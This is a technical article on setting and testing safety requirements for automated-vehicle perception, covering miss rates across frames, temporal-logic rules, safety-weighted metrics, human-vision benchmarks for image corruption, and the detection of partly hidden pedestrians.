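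The limit of 14 frames applies to one tracker at one speed, and other systems may tolerate far less. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) measured the effect of errors in simulation by inserting them directly into the list of objects that the braking software receives. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the list for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the car crashed in 27.3% of runs, compared with none in the same scenario without the errors.

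In these crashes, the vehicle ahead reappeared on the list before impact, but the controller treated it as a new object and started assessing the danger again. This resembles the Tempe crash, in which the software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. A controller that slowed down as soon as detections became unstable cut the share of runs with a crash to 9.4%, but increased travel time by 6.8%.

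The simulation used simple controllers and deliberately introduced errors, so the 27.3% is the chance of a crash once a gap has occurred, not a forecast for real traffic. The result still shows how strongly the requirement depends on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, 0.4 seconds is four frames. Even if misses are independent between frames and occur at a rate of 7%, the chance of four in a row is about 1 in 42,000, which is far too high when a car has many opportunities an hour to make that error.

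### Working back from an acceptable crash rate

Engineers can also work backwards from the number of crashes they are willing to accept to the miss rate they can allow. Aviation has a close parallel. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) considers software that detects a particular kind of airport sign while an aircraft taxis, and limits the average chance of missing the sign to less than 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. The software confirms a sign once it has found it in a minimum number of images, so the limit per operation can be converted into a limit per image.

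Suppose the vehicle takes ten images of the sign and the software needs to find it in three of them. If misses are independent between images, the software could miss the sign in about 22% of images and still meet the limit. This generous allowance would not hold if a parked truck hid the sign in eight images, because the software could then find it in at most two.

Suppose a company accepts one crash into a stopped car per 10 million kilometres. With a stopped car every 500 metres, that is one failure in 20 million encounters. If 1% of encounters are obstructed and nearly all the failures occur in these, the company can allow one failure in 200,000 obstructed encounters. The 14th root of 1/200,000 gives a maximum miss rate of about 42% per frame.

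So the detector must find the stopped car in at least 58% of frames when something obstructs the view. This is a more useful requirement than 93% on average, because it applies to the encounters in which the crashes happen. It is still too lenient if misses cluster within an obstructed encounter. A safer version would limit the share of encounters with 14 misses in a row, which testers can count directly. Either version depends on the company's estimate that 1% of encounters are obstructed. If the true share is 5%, crashes will be about five times as frequent as planned, even if the detector meets its requirement.

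### Requirements in temporal logic

Ordinary sentences are a poor way to state requirements about sequences of frames because they can be ambiguous. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives an example prompted by the Tempe crash: a newly detected object must receive a class within one second, after which the class must not change until the object disappears. Suppose the detector calls an object a cyclist and changes this to pedestrian a tenth of a second later, before the one second is up. This breaks the rule if "after which" refers to the moment the object first gets a class, but not if it refers to the end of the second.

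Temporal logic removes the ambiguity. It adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, such as □ for "at every moment from now on" and ◇≤1s for "at some moment within the next second". In simplified notation, with x an object that remains in view, the two readings are:

- □ ( new(x) → ◇≤1s □ settled(x) ), which lets the class change during the first second, as long as it then settles.
- □ ( class(x) = c → □ class(x) = c ), which forbids any change once the object has a class. A separate clause sets the one-second deadline for the first class.

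Hekmatnejad and colleagues found such a case when they ran a detector on images from KITTI. The detector relabelled a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third frame, less than a tenth of a second after the first. They count this as a violation, so they evidently intend the stricter reading. In Tempe, the system was still changing the woman's class more than four seconds after it first detected her, which breaks the rule on either reading.

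Where a ban on any change is too strict, they suggest requiring the correct class in at least 4 out of 5 frames. If c is 1 in a frame with the correct class and 0 in any other, the rule for every set of five successive frames is

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ ≥ 4

This requirement rules out the long runs of misses that cause crashes, but it also rules out many harmless errors. A detector with independent errors in 7% of frames would violate it in about 4% of all sets of five frames, although it would almost never miss an object 14 times in a row. The developers could therefore spend months removing scattered errors that the tracker already bridges. For the stopped car, a limit of eight consecutive misses within braking distance would suit the danger better, because the tracker drops the car at the ninth.

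Their language for such rules, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, can also express relations in space. A rule might require that objects not jump across the image between frames, or that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point. Software can check these rules on thousands of hours of driving without anyone having to label the recordings first. The checks also found inconsistent labels in public driving datasets.

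However, a consistency rule doesn't require the detector to be right. A detector that steadily labelled the woman in Tempe a vehicle would pass. The example also starts from a newly detected object, so it doesn't cover pedestrians the detector misses entirely. To find these failures, testers still need recordings in which people have marked every pedestrian.

### What false positives cost

The limit on misses needs a matching limit on false alarms, but the number of false alarms per image is a poor guide to how a car will behave. Feifel and colleagues set each detector to miss as few nearby pedestrians as possible, and the lowest rate they found was 0.48 ghost detections per image. At ten frames a second, that is almost five every second. A company that accepts one needless emergency stop in 10,000 kilometres, at an average of 50 km/h, can allow only one in 7.2 million frames. The tracker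 and the braking logic therefore have to filter out nearly all ghost detections.

Ganiuly and colleagues also ran tests without such a filter. A phantom obstacle on the highway triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, and in most of these the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The car never hit anything, but braking hard in front of other traffic risks a rear-end collision. Requiring an obstacle to be present in three successive frames before emergency braking reduced false emergency stops by 63.7%.

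The three-frame rule adds little delay when the detector works well. With a 7% miss rate and independent frames, it takes 3.5 frames on average to get three detections in a row. But if a hedge partly hides a pedestrian and the detector finds them in only half the frames, the average rises to 14. At ten frames a second and 50 km/h, the car would travel about 19 metres before the software confirmed the detection, and the braking formula allows only 6 metres for processing. So a filter that works well in clear view may cause a crash when the pedestrian is partly hidden, and testers should measure the detector and its filter together.

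*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a braking monitor with a similar trade-off. In trials with objects crossing the car's path, the monitor braked in only 1.1% of the cases that required no braking. But it commanded no braking in about a quarter of the collisions that the car could have avoided, responding to 26,276 of 34,663. Once an object has been in view for three scans, the monitor normally has to rate several scans in a row as urgent before it brakes, and it rates a pedestrian 0.4 metres wide as urgent only when the gap is already small.

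Filters of this kind also rely on false positives being brief. Many are, but a poster of a person or a reflection in a shop window can cause the same false detection in frame after frame, just as a hedge can cause the same missed detection.

### Weighting errors by danger

Most errors in a benchmark would never affect safety, so several researchers have tried to weight each error by the danger it creates. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) uses separate measures for missed objects and false positives.

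For a miss, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid the object. If the object moves at a constant speed or stands still, the deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t))

where Δv is the speed at which the car closes on the object, R the distance between them and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. Consider a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 50 km/h. If the detector finds the vehicle at 30 metres, the car needs to brake at 3.7 m/s². If it finds the vehicle only at 15 metres, the car needs 8.9 m/s², close to the limit of good tyres on a dry road. The measure, called the Maximum Deceleration Rate, is the highest value reached while the detector is missing the object. Kaul and colleagues consider anything above 4 m/s² critical.

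False Speed Reduction is the average braking a false positive would require, multiplied by the time it lasts. In one scene, a false positive that required gentle braking of 1.46 m/s² lasted 12 seconds and scored 17.5 m/s. Another required 6.4 m/s² but lasted only 1.5 seconds, and scored 9.5 m/s. The scores are better understood as an index than as a real loss of speed, because the highest reported is 200 m/s, which is faster than any road car can travel.

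They applied the measures to three detection systems on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The weighting also changed which system looked worse. On nuScenes, CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its phantoms would have caused a third less needless braking in total because they were milder or shorter. BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, had fewer than a tenth as many phantoms as either, but it had the most critical misses, 919 cars against 696 for AB3DMOT. All three ran at the same confidence threshold, which doesn't give them the same balance between misses and false alarms, so a different setting might reverse the comparison.

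A serious weakness of the measures is that they ignore lanes and kerbs and treat any object the car could conceivably hit within five seconds as being in its way. As a result, about 90% of the missed cars counted as critical were outside the car's path, and half of these were more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to pick out errors that deserve a closer look, not to certify a system.

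*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes a single score from 0 to 1. The score starts from the quality of detection and tracking, then falls if the system takes too long to detect an object or misses one that the car might hit. A miss multiplies the score for that frame by 0.75 if it could cause minor injuries, by 0.5 if it could cause serious injuries, and by 0 if it would probably kill somebody.

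In one example, a detector finds five of nine road users and makes no false detections, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. Its safety score is 0 because one of the four it missed is a cyclist in the car's path. The safety score can also rank detectors differently from mAP. On KITTI, an older detector called Faster R-CNN scored higher than YOLOv3 on mAP (0.64 to 0.51), but YOLOv3 scored slightly higher on safety (0.48 to 0.46).

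A single score is convenient for comparing systems but makes a poor pass mark. Volk and colleagues label scores above 0.4 and up to 0.6 "good", with a low probability of minor injuries. But a frame scores 0.5, and so is labelled "good", if the system misses someone it could seriously injure and detects everything else perfectly. A company that uses the score in a requirement should therefore set a separate limit on such misses, so that good detection elsewhere cannot offset them.

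## Using human sight as the standard

The braking calculations show how often a detector may miss a stopped car, but not how much frost or blur it must handle. That requirement needs a limit, because no software can find a pedestrian in an image that fog has turned completely white. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes basing this limit on human eyesight. If a change to an image does not affect people's recognition, it should not affect the software's either.

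Using human sight as the standard rules out impossible demands. If people can recognise a car through frost, the image must still contain enough information to recognise it. With this standard, engineers also do not have to specify what a car looks like in pixels.

### Measuring how much an image has changed

Researchers usually degrade test images by adjusting a setting, such as the amount of brightness they add. The setting is a poor guide to how hard the image is to recognise, since the same increase can reveal a car in a dark photograph but wash one out in a pale photograph. Hu and colleagues instead measure the effect on the image, using an existing score called visual information fidelity (VIF). *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes VIF as the information a person could extract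 from the degraded image, divided by the information they could extract from the original. A computer estimates both amounts from statistical models of natural images and human vision.

The visual change, written Δv, is then

- Δv = 0, if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image
- Δv = 1 − VIF, otherwise

A visual change of 1 means that all the visual information is gone. In one set of examples from Shen and colleagues, a trace of frost scores 0.005, and two heavier layers score 0.71 and 0.96.

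The calculation needs the undamaged original image. A car driving through fog has only the foggy image, so it cannot use this measure to check whether the fog is within the limit. The measure also has no fixed relation to the physical quantities used in the operational design domain, such as millimetres of rain an hour. Engineers could link the two by photographing the same parked cars with a fixed camera, once in dry weather and again in measured rain.

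### Correctness and consistency

Hu and colleagues turn the idea into two requirements, each with its own limit on visual change.

**Correctness-preservation** compares the software's answers with the truth. Its accuracy on changed images, up to a limit t_c, must be at least as high as on the originals:

accuracy(Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ accuracy(originals)

**Prediction-preservation** compares the software's answers before and after the change, whether or not they are right. The share of answers that stay the same, up to a limit t_p, must be at least as high as for images with only a tiny change, ε:

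same answers(Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ same answers(Δv ≤ ε)

Because this comparison doesn't need the true answers, a company can run it on recordings that nobody has labelled.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the requirements with ResNet50, a widely used classifier, using three photographs and six versions of them with altered brightness. ResNet50 classifies a third of the originals and a third of the altered versions correctly, so it meets correctness-preservation. It fails prediction-preservation because its prediction stays the same for all three of the least altered versions but for only five of the six overall.

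The example shows a weakness in the proposal. People's performance determines how far the images may change, but the software only has to match its own performance on clear images. A classifier that gets two thirds of clear images wrong can pass if it does no worse in frost. A company therefore also needs a minimum standard for clear conditions, which it can derive from braking distance and an acceptable crash rate.

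### Finding the human-tolerated range

To find the limits, Hu and colleagues ran an online experiment with about 2,000 people. They used the CV-HAZOP checklist to select eight image changes that could cause danger on the road. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and then chose "car" or "not car". For each type of change, the experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and changed images, and five people labelled each image, which produced 80,000 answers. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

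Hu and colleagues then sorted the answers by visual change and looked for the level at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. Everything up to that level is the human-tolerated range. The table gives the limits for photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. (For brightness, an example in the paper's text has slightly lower figures than its table, which is the source used here.)

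| Change to the image | Limit for correctness (t_c) | Limit for consistency (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise (random speckle) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People can evidently recognise a car from very little of the original information, except when the colours change at random. When the contrast was changed, their answers became less consistent at 0.28, but their accuracy held up to 0.77, presumably because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

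These limits mark where a decline becomes detectable, which may be some way beyond where it begins. A smaller experiment would be less able to detect a decline, so it would tend to produce a wider range and a stricter requirement for the software. A company that runs its own experiment should therefore fix the number of participants before it sees any results.

A carmaker would probably have to run its own experiment on human sight. When Hu and colleagues recalculated the results from random subsets of 60% of the images, the curves barely changed, so the limits should hold for other photographs of the same kind. But the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry pictures. A car's camera has its own resolution and typical scenes, so it may need different limits.

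### Checking a classifier against the limits

To check ResNet50 against the limit for Gaussian noise, Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 images and compared its accuracy with and without noise. On average, accuracy was 0.0045 lower with noise, or just under half a percentage point. The standard deviation of this gap was 0.0061. To pass, the software must show with 95% confidence that the gap is zero or less. The upper bound is

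0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

This is above zero, so the check has not shown that ResNet50 meets the requirement. Hu and colleagues conclude that it "does not satisfy" the requirement, but the check has not shown a violation either. That would require a lower bound above zero, and the lower bound is 0.0045 − 0.0100, or about −0.0055, so ResNet50 might even be half a point better with noise.

A proven violation and an unclear result have much the same effect on the decision to release the software, since the developer has to prove that it is reliable. The difference is important to an engineer, though, because a proven violation means the software needs work, while an unclear result may only mean the test was too small.

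In this case the test was almost certainly too small. ResNet50 was right on 99.53% of the original images, so noise could improve its accuracy by 0.47 points at most. With the same standard deviation, even a perfect score on the noisy images would have left the upper bound at about half a point, and ResNet50 would still have failed. More batches would not help, because the standard deviation measures how much results vary between batches of 50. Larger batches would help, as would a requirement, fixed in advance, that permits a small loss of accuracy.

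Hu and colleagues checked 13 classifiers in this way, and none met either requirement with 95% confidence. The estimated accuracy losses were 0.1 to 0.5 points on ImageNet photographs and 0.8 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 pictures. Several ImageNet classifiers slightly exceeded the prediction-preservation requirement, though not by enough to rule out chance. The consistency check also revealed a weakness in one classifier, which ranked last of seven for keeping its answers the same under JPEG compression, despite ranking second for accuracy both on an existing benchmark and by the correctness check.

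The small accuracy losses on ImageNet could still mean many missed cars, because accuracy also counts correct "not car" answers. If one image in a hundred contained a car, a classifier that never reported cars would be 99% accurate in any weather. A requirement for a vehicle should instead compare miss rates at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Where people stop being the better judges

Shen and colleagues extended the comparison to the full range of visual change, from an untouched image to one with no information left. They tested 21 neural networks and 7,718 people on 14 corruptions, again with 200 milliseconds per image but with 16 classes to choose from. No network matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur. But when Gaussian noise raised the visual change above 0.85, the three best networks were more accurate than people. So if a requirement covers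 only the changes under which people can still recognise objects, the software may be able to meet a stricter one.

Four kinds of noise affected people in the same way, so researchers can measure human performance on one and reuse the result for the others. The networks, however, mostly performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, so testers have to run the software on each kind separately.

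Training can narrow the gap. Shen and colleagues retrained a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 images that covered the wider range of changes. Its score under frost rose from 0.52 to 0.69, on an index where 1 means the network is at least as accurate as people at every level of change.

### Partly hidden vehicles

None of the eight changes hides part of a car. VIF, the visual-change measure, suits changes that fade an image or add noise to it, but it would measure occlusion poorly. A pedestrian 93 pixels tall and 35 wide covers about 0.16% of a two-megapixel image, so a van could hide them completely while the score for the whole image hardly changed. Occlusion needs its own scale, such as the visibility ratio, and its own experiments with people.

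*Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) compared people with computer models on 500 images of cars, buses, bicycles, motorbikes and aeroplanes. Animals, furniture and other objects pasted over each vehicle hid 60% to 80% of it in most images. The 25 participants had unlimited time to type the name of the object inside a red box. They were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% to 62.6% for three standard networks that had scored about 90% or more on the unobstructed images. A model that recognises parts, such as wheels and number plates, and checks whether their positions fit together scored 67.0%.

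The gap between people and networks may be smaller than it appears. The human figure leaves out 5,359 of about 24,700 answers because they fitted either none of the five classes or more than one. If all of these counted as wrong, people would score about 73%. This is probably too harsh, because the participants didn't know the five classes, while the networks had to choose one of them. Still, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from eyesight and how much from the scoring rules.

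In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) criticise the experiment for using old networks and pasted objects, which make the scenes unrealistic. They instead used real occlusion from video, with 23 classes, and compared newer networks with 20 people, leaving out the two who did worst.

| Share of images classified correctly | Fully visible | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
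|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B (best network, a transformer) | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| VGG-16 (older network) | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet (built for occlusion) | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

The best network was almost as good as people. With 184 images at each level, the 2.8-point difference on heavily hidden objects is about five images and could easily be chance. CompositionalNet, which also works from parts, did worst, so the advantage Zhu and colleagues found for their model may not carry over to more varied scenes. Networks still had more trouble than people with objects seen through gaps in something like a fence or leaves, which on the road could include a pedestrian behind railings.

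These results are only indirect evidence about cars. Kassaw and colleagues removed the vehicle class because it had too few fully visible examples, and they selected large, sharp images for the comparison with people.

In the table, people's accuracy had already dropped by 8.5 points on objects up to half hidden. A requirement limited to changes that people tolerate would therefore leave out much ordinary occlusion, perhaps including the child hidden to the chest by a parked car. A better requirement would be that the software lose no more accuracy than people do at each level of occlusion. Even then, matching people would not be enough if both missed the child too often for the car to stop safely.

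### From classifiers to detectors

All these experiments tested classification, but a car needs a detector. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, tried an early version of the human-based requirement on an object detector, and Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, developed a fuller method. It splits detection into locating an object and classifying what has been located:

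precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of classifying located objects

If 90% of the locations a detector reports are right and it gives 90% of those the right class, its overall precision is 81%. Frost that reduces neither percentage can't reduce their product, so a detector that meets the separate requirements for locating and classifying objects also meets the combined one. A detector can meet the combined requirement without meeting both separate ones, because an improvement in locating objects can offset a decline in classifying them.

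Scoring locating and classifying separately can reveal differences between detectors with the same benchmark score. Two detectors both had an average precision of 0.39 for people. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully they met each requirement, one scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for classifying, while the other scored 0.81 for locating and 0.73 for classifying. A car that brakes for anything in its lane depends mainly on locating. Uber's test car in Tempe needed both because it used the class it assigned to the woman to predict her path.

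Precision doesn't count the pedestrians a detector misses, so the human limits must also reflect recall. According to *Reliability Requirements*, a supplement to DecompoVision, the method estimates one human-tolerated range for precision and another for recall, then uses the smaller. This is the lenient choice, because if people begin to miss pedestrians in light frost, the detector doesn't have to handle anything heavier. The human experiments for detection covered only frost and changes in brightness, according to another supplement, *Human Experiment*, so most road conditions still lack a limit.

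### A glance at a photograph compared with driving

Hu and colleagues chose 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with networks fair, since a longer look gives the brain time to reprocess the image, but that kind of fairness is not a safety consideration. A car at 50 km/h travels less than 3 metres in that time, and a driver who is unsure about a shape at the roadside can keep looking as it gets closer and starts to move. The short viewing time therefore makes the experiment underestimate people and set too lenient a limit. The simple task has the opposite effect, because participants had one picture and one question, while a driver has to watch a whole street without knowing where a pedestrian will appear. These experiments don't show which effect is larger. A better test for this purpose would show people video from a driver's seat and record the distance at which they first notice each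 pedestrian.

The experiment screened out participants who failed its attention checks, so its standard is an attentive person, who should do better than a distracted driver. Some crashes happen because the person wasn't looking, as with the operator in Tempe, and these are not a reason to reject that standard. The standard is weaker where attentive people make systematic mistakes, and software should not be excused for making the same mistakes. For example, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) found that people searching a scene often miss objects of an unusual size for their surroundings, while deep neural networks do not.

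Vehicles also have sensors that people lack. Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan, whose ratings appear in Automotive Fleet, judges people good at detecting and classifying objects but only fair at estimating distance. He rates radar good at detecting objects and estimating distance but poor at classifying them. A requirement based on human sight would give developers no reason to fit a radar that detects a stopped vehicle in fog too thick for people to see through. The method is also hard to apply to lidar, because people have a lifetime of practice at recognising pedestrians by eye but almost none at finding them in a cloud of laser points. If people failed at that task, it would be a poor reason to relax the requirement. For these sensors, engineers have to base the limits on the braking distance and the conditions in which the car will drive.

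## Testing recognition of partly hidden pedestrians and cars

A test of occlusion has to state how much of each object is hidden. Otherwise, a detector that finds almost everyone in full view can score well while missing most of the people who are visible only from the shoulders up. Research on pedestrian detection has produced a scale for measuring occlusion, a standard score and years of published results, all of which are useful for setting a requirement. However, the standard test leaves out some of the pedestrians who are in the most danger.

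### Visibility ratios and occlusion levels

Each pedestrian in CityPersons has two boxes, one around the whole body, including an estimate of the hidden part, and one around the part that shows. The visibility ratio compares them:

v = area of the visible box / area of the full box

Suppose a pedestrian's full box is 190 pixels tall and a parked car hides the lower 60% of it. The visible box is 76 pixels tall and just as wide, so v is 0.4.

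Researchers use the ratio to divide the pedestrians into subsets. Feifel and colleagues list four, all limited to people at least 50 pixels tall.

| Subset | Visibility ratio |
|---|---|
| Bare | 0.90 to 1 |
| Partial | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| Reasonable (bare and partial together) | 0.65 to 1 |
| Heavy | Below 0.65 |

Most published comparisons use the reasonable subset, and the heavy subset is less standardised. *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Khan, Nawaz and Dengel, 2023) leaves out of the heavy subset everyone with a visibility ratio below 0.2. This removes some of the hardest cases, such as a person whose head alone shows above a hedge. A table note in *Mean Height Aided Post-Processing for Pedestrian Detection* (2024) confirms that definitions with and without this cutoff are both in use. The difference probably explains why the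 detector PRNet has a heavy score of 53.3% in Feifel and colleagues' table but 42.0% in Khan and colleagues' (lower is better), even though its score on the reasonable subset is the same in both.

The ratio also compares boxes, not pixels. If a lamppost hides a vertical strip down the middle of someone's body, the visible box still reaches from one side of the body to the other, so v is 1.

KITTI labels both cars and pedestrians on a coarser scale: 0 for fully visible, 1 for partly occluded, 2 for largely occluded and 3 for unknown. The levels aren't defined by percentages, so engineers can't convert a KITTI result into a visibility ratio.

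Most recordings from a company's own cars have no occlusion labels. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating occlusion from two measurements of distance. A detector's box usually spans the whole person even when something hides part of them, so the height of the box gives a roughly correct distance. A separate network estimates the distance to each visible surface, and the nearest surface inside the box often belongs to the obstacle. For one partly hidden pedestrian, the box height gave 20.8 metres and the nearest surface 13.6 metres, which suggests that something was standing in front. On KITTI, the method ranks a heavily occluded pedestrian as more occluded than a fully visible one about 91% of the time, and a partly occluded pedestrian 78% of the time. Testers could use it to sort recordings by occlusion, but it can't reveal people the detector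 missed, because it needs a box for each person.

### The log-average miss rate

The usual score for pedestrian detectors is the log-average miss rate (LAMR):

LAMR = exp( (1/9) × Σ ln MR(fᵢ) )

Here f₁ to f₉ are nine levels of false positives per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. MR(fᵢ) is the detector's miss rate at the lowest confidence threshold that keeps false positives per image at or below fᵢ. The table gives an invented example.

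| False positives per image | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 24% | 19% | 15% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 4% |

The ordinary average of these miss rates is 13.9%. The LAMR is lower, at 11.3%, because it averages their logarithms, which gives equal weight to equal proportional changes. Halving the last figure from 4% to 2% therefore improves the score as much as halving the first from 30% to 15%.

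A car would run this detector at a single threshold, where the miss rate could be 4% or 30% even though the LAMR is 11.3%. Feifel and colleagues found that the curves of several detectors were close together in the middle and furthest apart at the ends. A car that must not miss anyone nearby needs a low threshold, which produces many false positives, and the LAMR gives little weight to that end of the curve.

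### How an obstacle causes a miss

The simplest reason for a miss is that the parts the network relies on are hidden. *Optimal Proposal Learning for Deployable End-to-End Pedestrian Detection* (2023) notes that small or heavily occluded pedestrians rarely get confidence scores as high as those of pedestrians who are easy to detect. A detector might give a woman in full view a score of 0.82, but only 0.35 when she is partly hidden behind a car. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would discard the second detection even though it was correct.

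The obstacle also adds misleading information. A detector turns each patch of the image into numbers, called features, that summarise its contents. If a patch includes a pedestrian's shoulder and the roof of a car, its features describe a mixture of the two. *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this gets worse when the detector combines features from several scales. The finest scale may pick up part of the person's outline while the coarsest picks up only background, and merging them can weaken what little evidence there was of the person.

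In its last step, a detector can discard even a pedestrian with a good score. Detectors tend to produce several overlapping boxes for each person, so most use non-maximum suppression to remove duplicates. This procedure keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, then repeats this with the remaining boxes. It cannot distinguish a duplicate from the box of a second person standing close behind the first.

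Suppose two people of the same size stand one behind the other, and each box is 60 pixels wide and 150 tall. The person behind is 15 pixels further to the right. For boxes of equal size at the same height,

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

where w is their width and d the sideways distance between them. This gives 45 / 75, or 0.6. If the limit is 0.5 and the front person has the higher confidence, the procedure deletes the person behind.

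Raising the overlap limit to 0.7 would keep the second person's box, but it would also keep a duplicate box 15 pixels to one side of the front person's, producing a false positive. With a limit of 0.5, the procedure deletes any box that is less than a third of its width to the side of a box with a higher confidence score. For a box whose width represents 0.7 metres in the street, that is about 23 centimetres.

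Failing to detect a pedestrian partly hidden behind another is often harmless, because the car brakes for the one in front. It becomes dangerous if the person in front waits at the kerb and the other walks out. Their bounding boxes soon separate and the detector can report both, but the tracker then has no earlier positions for the second person to show that they are moving into the road.

### Detectors designed for occlusion

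A **part-based** detector looks for the head, torso and legs separately and combines the results, so a clear view of the head and shoulders can be enough. A **compositional** detector also models how the parts fit together and allows for some being hidden behind other objects. Suppose a part-based detector adds 2 points for a head and 1 for a torso, subtracts 2 if it finds no legs, and needs 2 points to report a pedestrian. Someone whose legs are hidden behind a parked car scores 1 and goes unreported. A compositional detector using the same points can recognise a car door where the legs should be and subtract nothing, giving a score of 3.

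A network designed to tolerate missing parts may mistake a round sign above a parked car for a pedestrian's head. In the comparisons with human vision, one such design beat standard networks in one experiment, but another came last in a later experiment.

**Set-prediction** detectors avoid non-maximum suppression. *CrowdQuery* (2025) calls them query-based and contrasts them with older designs, which usually need that step. The network has a fixed number of slots, called queries, and each outputs one object or nothing. During training, an algorithm pairs every real pedestrian with exactly one query and penalises any other query that outputs the same person. The network learns to avoid duplicates, so it can detect two people whose boxes almost coincide.

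*Optimal Proposal Learning for Deployable End-to-End Pedestrian Detection* notes that one-to-one pairing makes heavily occluded people harder to learn. An ordinary detector might treat ten slightly different boxes around a half-hidden man as correct examples, but one-to-one pairing leaves only one. Such people are already scarce in the training images.

Other researchers keep non-maximum suppression but adapt it. *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2025) has the network estimate how crowded each part of the image is, then adjusts the overlap limit to match. Together with a related change to training, this lowered the miss-rate score on CityPersons by 0.7 points compared with the best earlier method in its comparison. Wang and colleagues instead adjust the confidence scores. When only a head shows, a detector may give a high score to a box that fits the body badly, and that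 box can then suppress a better one. They subtract a penalty from the score that grows with the uncertainty about the body's edges. This penalty and two changes to the network raised recall on CityPersons from 51.3% to 52.9% and precision from 76.0% to 79.7%. Because precision rose too, the small gain in recall can't have come simply from a lower threshold.

Developers can also add artificial occlusion to the training images. Khan and colleagues blend pairs of street scenes so that people appear faintly through other objects, and they say this improves results under heavy occlusion. Their own breakdown gives little support for this, because blending left the heavy-occlusion score unchanged at 32.7% in the larger of their two detectors and cut it by only half a point in the smaller one. Blending did clearly help with small pedestrians.

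Improvements on one dataset may not carry over to another. Onyenweaku and colleagues masked parts of pedestrians during training, which raised mAP by 0.041 on KITTI's hard cases but did not improve it on CityPersons. Giving the detector estimated distances as an extra input made it less accurate.

### CityPersons scores since 2019

The table shows LAMR scores on the CityPersons validation images. The scores up to 2023 come from Khan and colleagues, whose own detector is LSFM. The last two come from *CLIP-Guided Adaptable Self-Supervised Learning for Human-Centric Visual Tasks* (2026), which presents the CLASP training method.

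| Detector | Reasonable | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| CSP (2019) | 11.0% | 49.3% |
| F2DNet (2022) | 8.7% | 32.6% |
| LSFM (2023) | 8.5% | 31.9% |
| F2DNet, first trained on two other street datasets | 6.8% | 26.0% |
| LSFM, first trained on two other street datasets | 6.7% | 23.5% |
| PedesFormer (as reported in 2026) | 9.2% | 36.9% |
| CSP with CLASP training (2026) | 9.2% | 37.4% |

Heavy scores fell by about a third between 2019 and 2022, but they are still three to four times as high as reasonable scores. Training F2DNet on more street images lowered its heavy score by 6.6 points, while switching to a new design, LSFM, on the same data lowered it by only 0.7.

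The figures from 2026 are worse than those from 2023. CLASP is a general method for training networks on images of people, and the detector it uses here is CSP, from 2019. It cut CSP's heavy score by 12 points, a large improvement for an old design. The comparison in the CLASP paper leaves out F2DNet and LSFM, so a buyer who read only its table would think 37% was about the best a detector could do. The scores also may not be strictly comparable, because the heavy subset has two definitions. F2DNet's 32.6% appears under one definition in Feifel and colleagues' table and under the other in Khan and colleagues', so at least one label is probably wrong.

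LSFM roughly matched people on the reasonable subset of Caltech, an older dataset, scoring 0.87% against a human baseline of 0.88%. Khan and colleagues say it beat people, but a difference of 0.01 percentage points is no real lead, and the comparison covers only pedestrians who are mostly visible. On Caltech's heavily occluded pedestrians, LSFM's best score was 19.5%.

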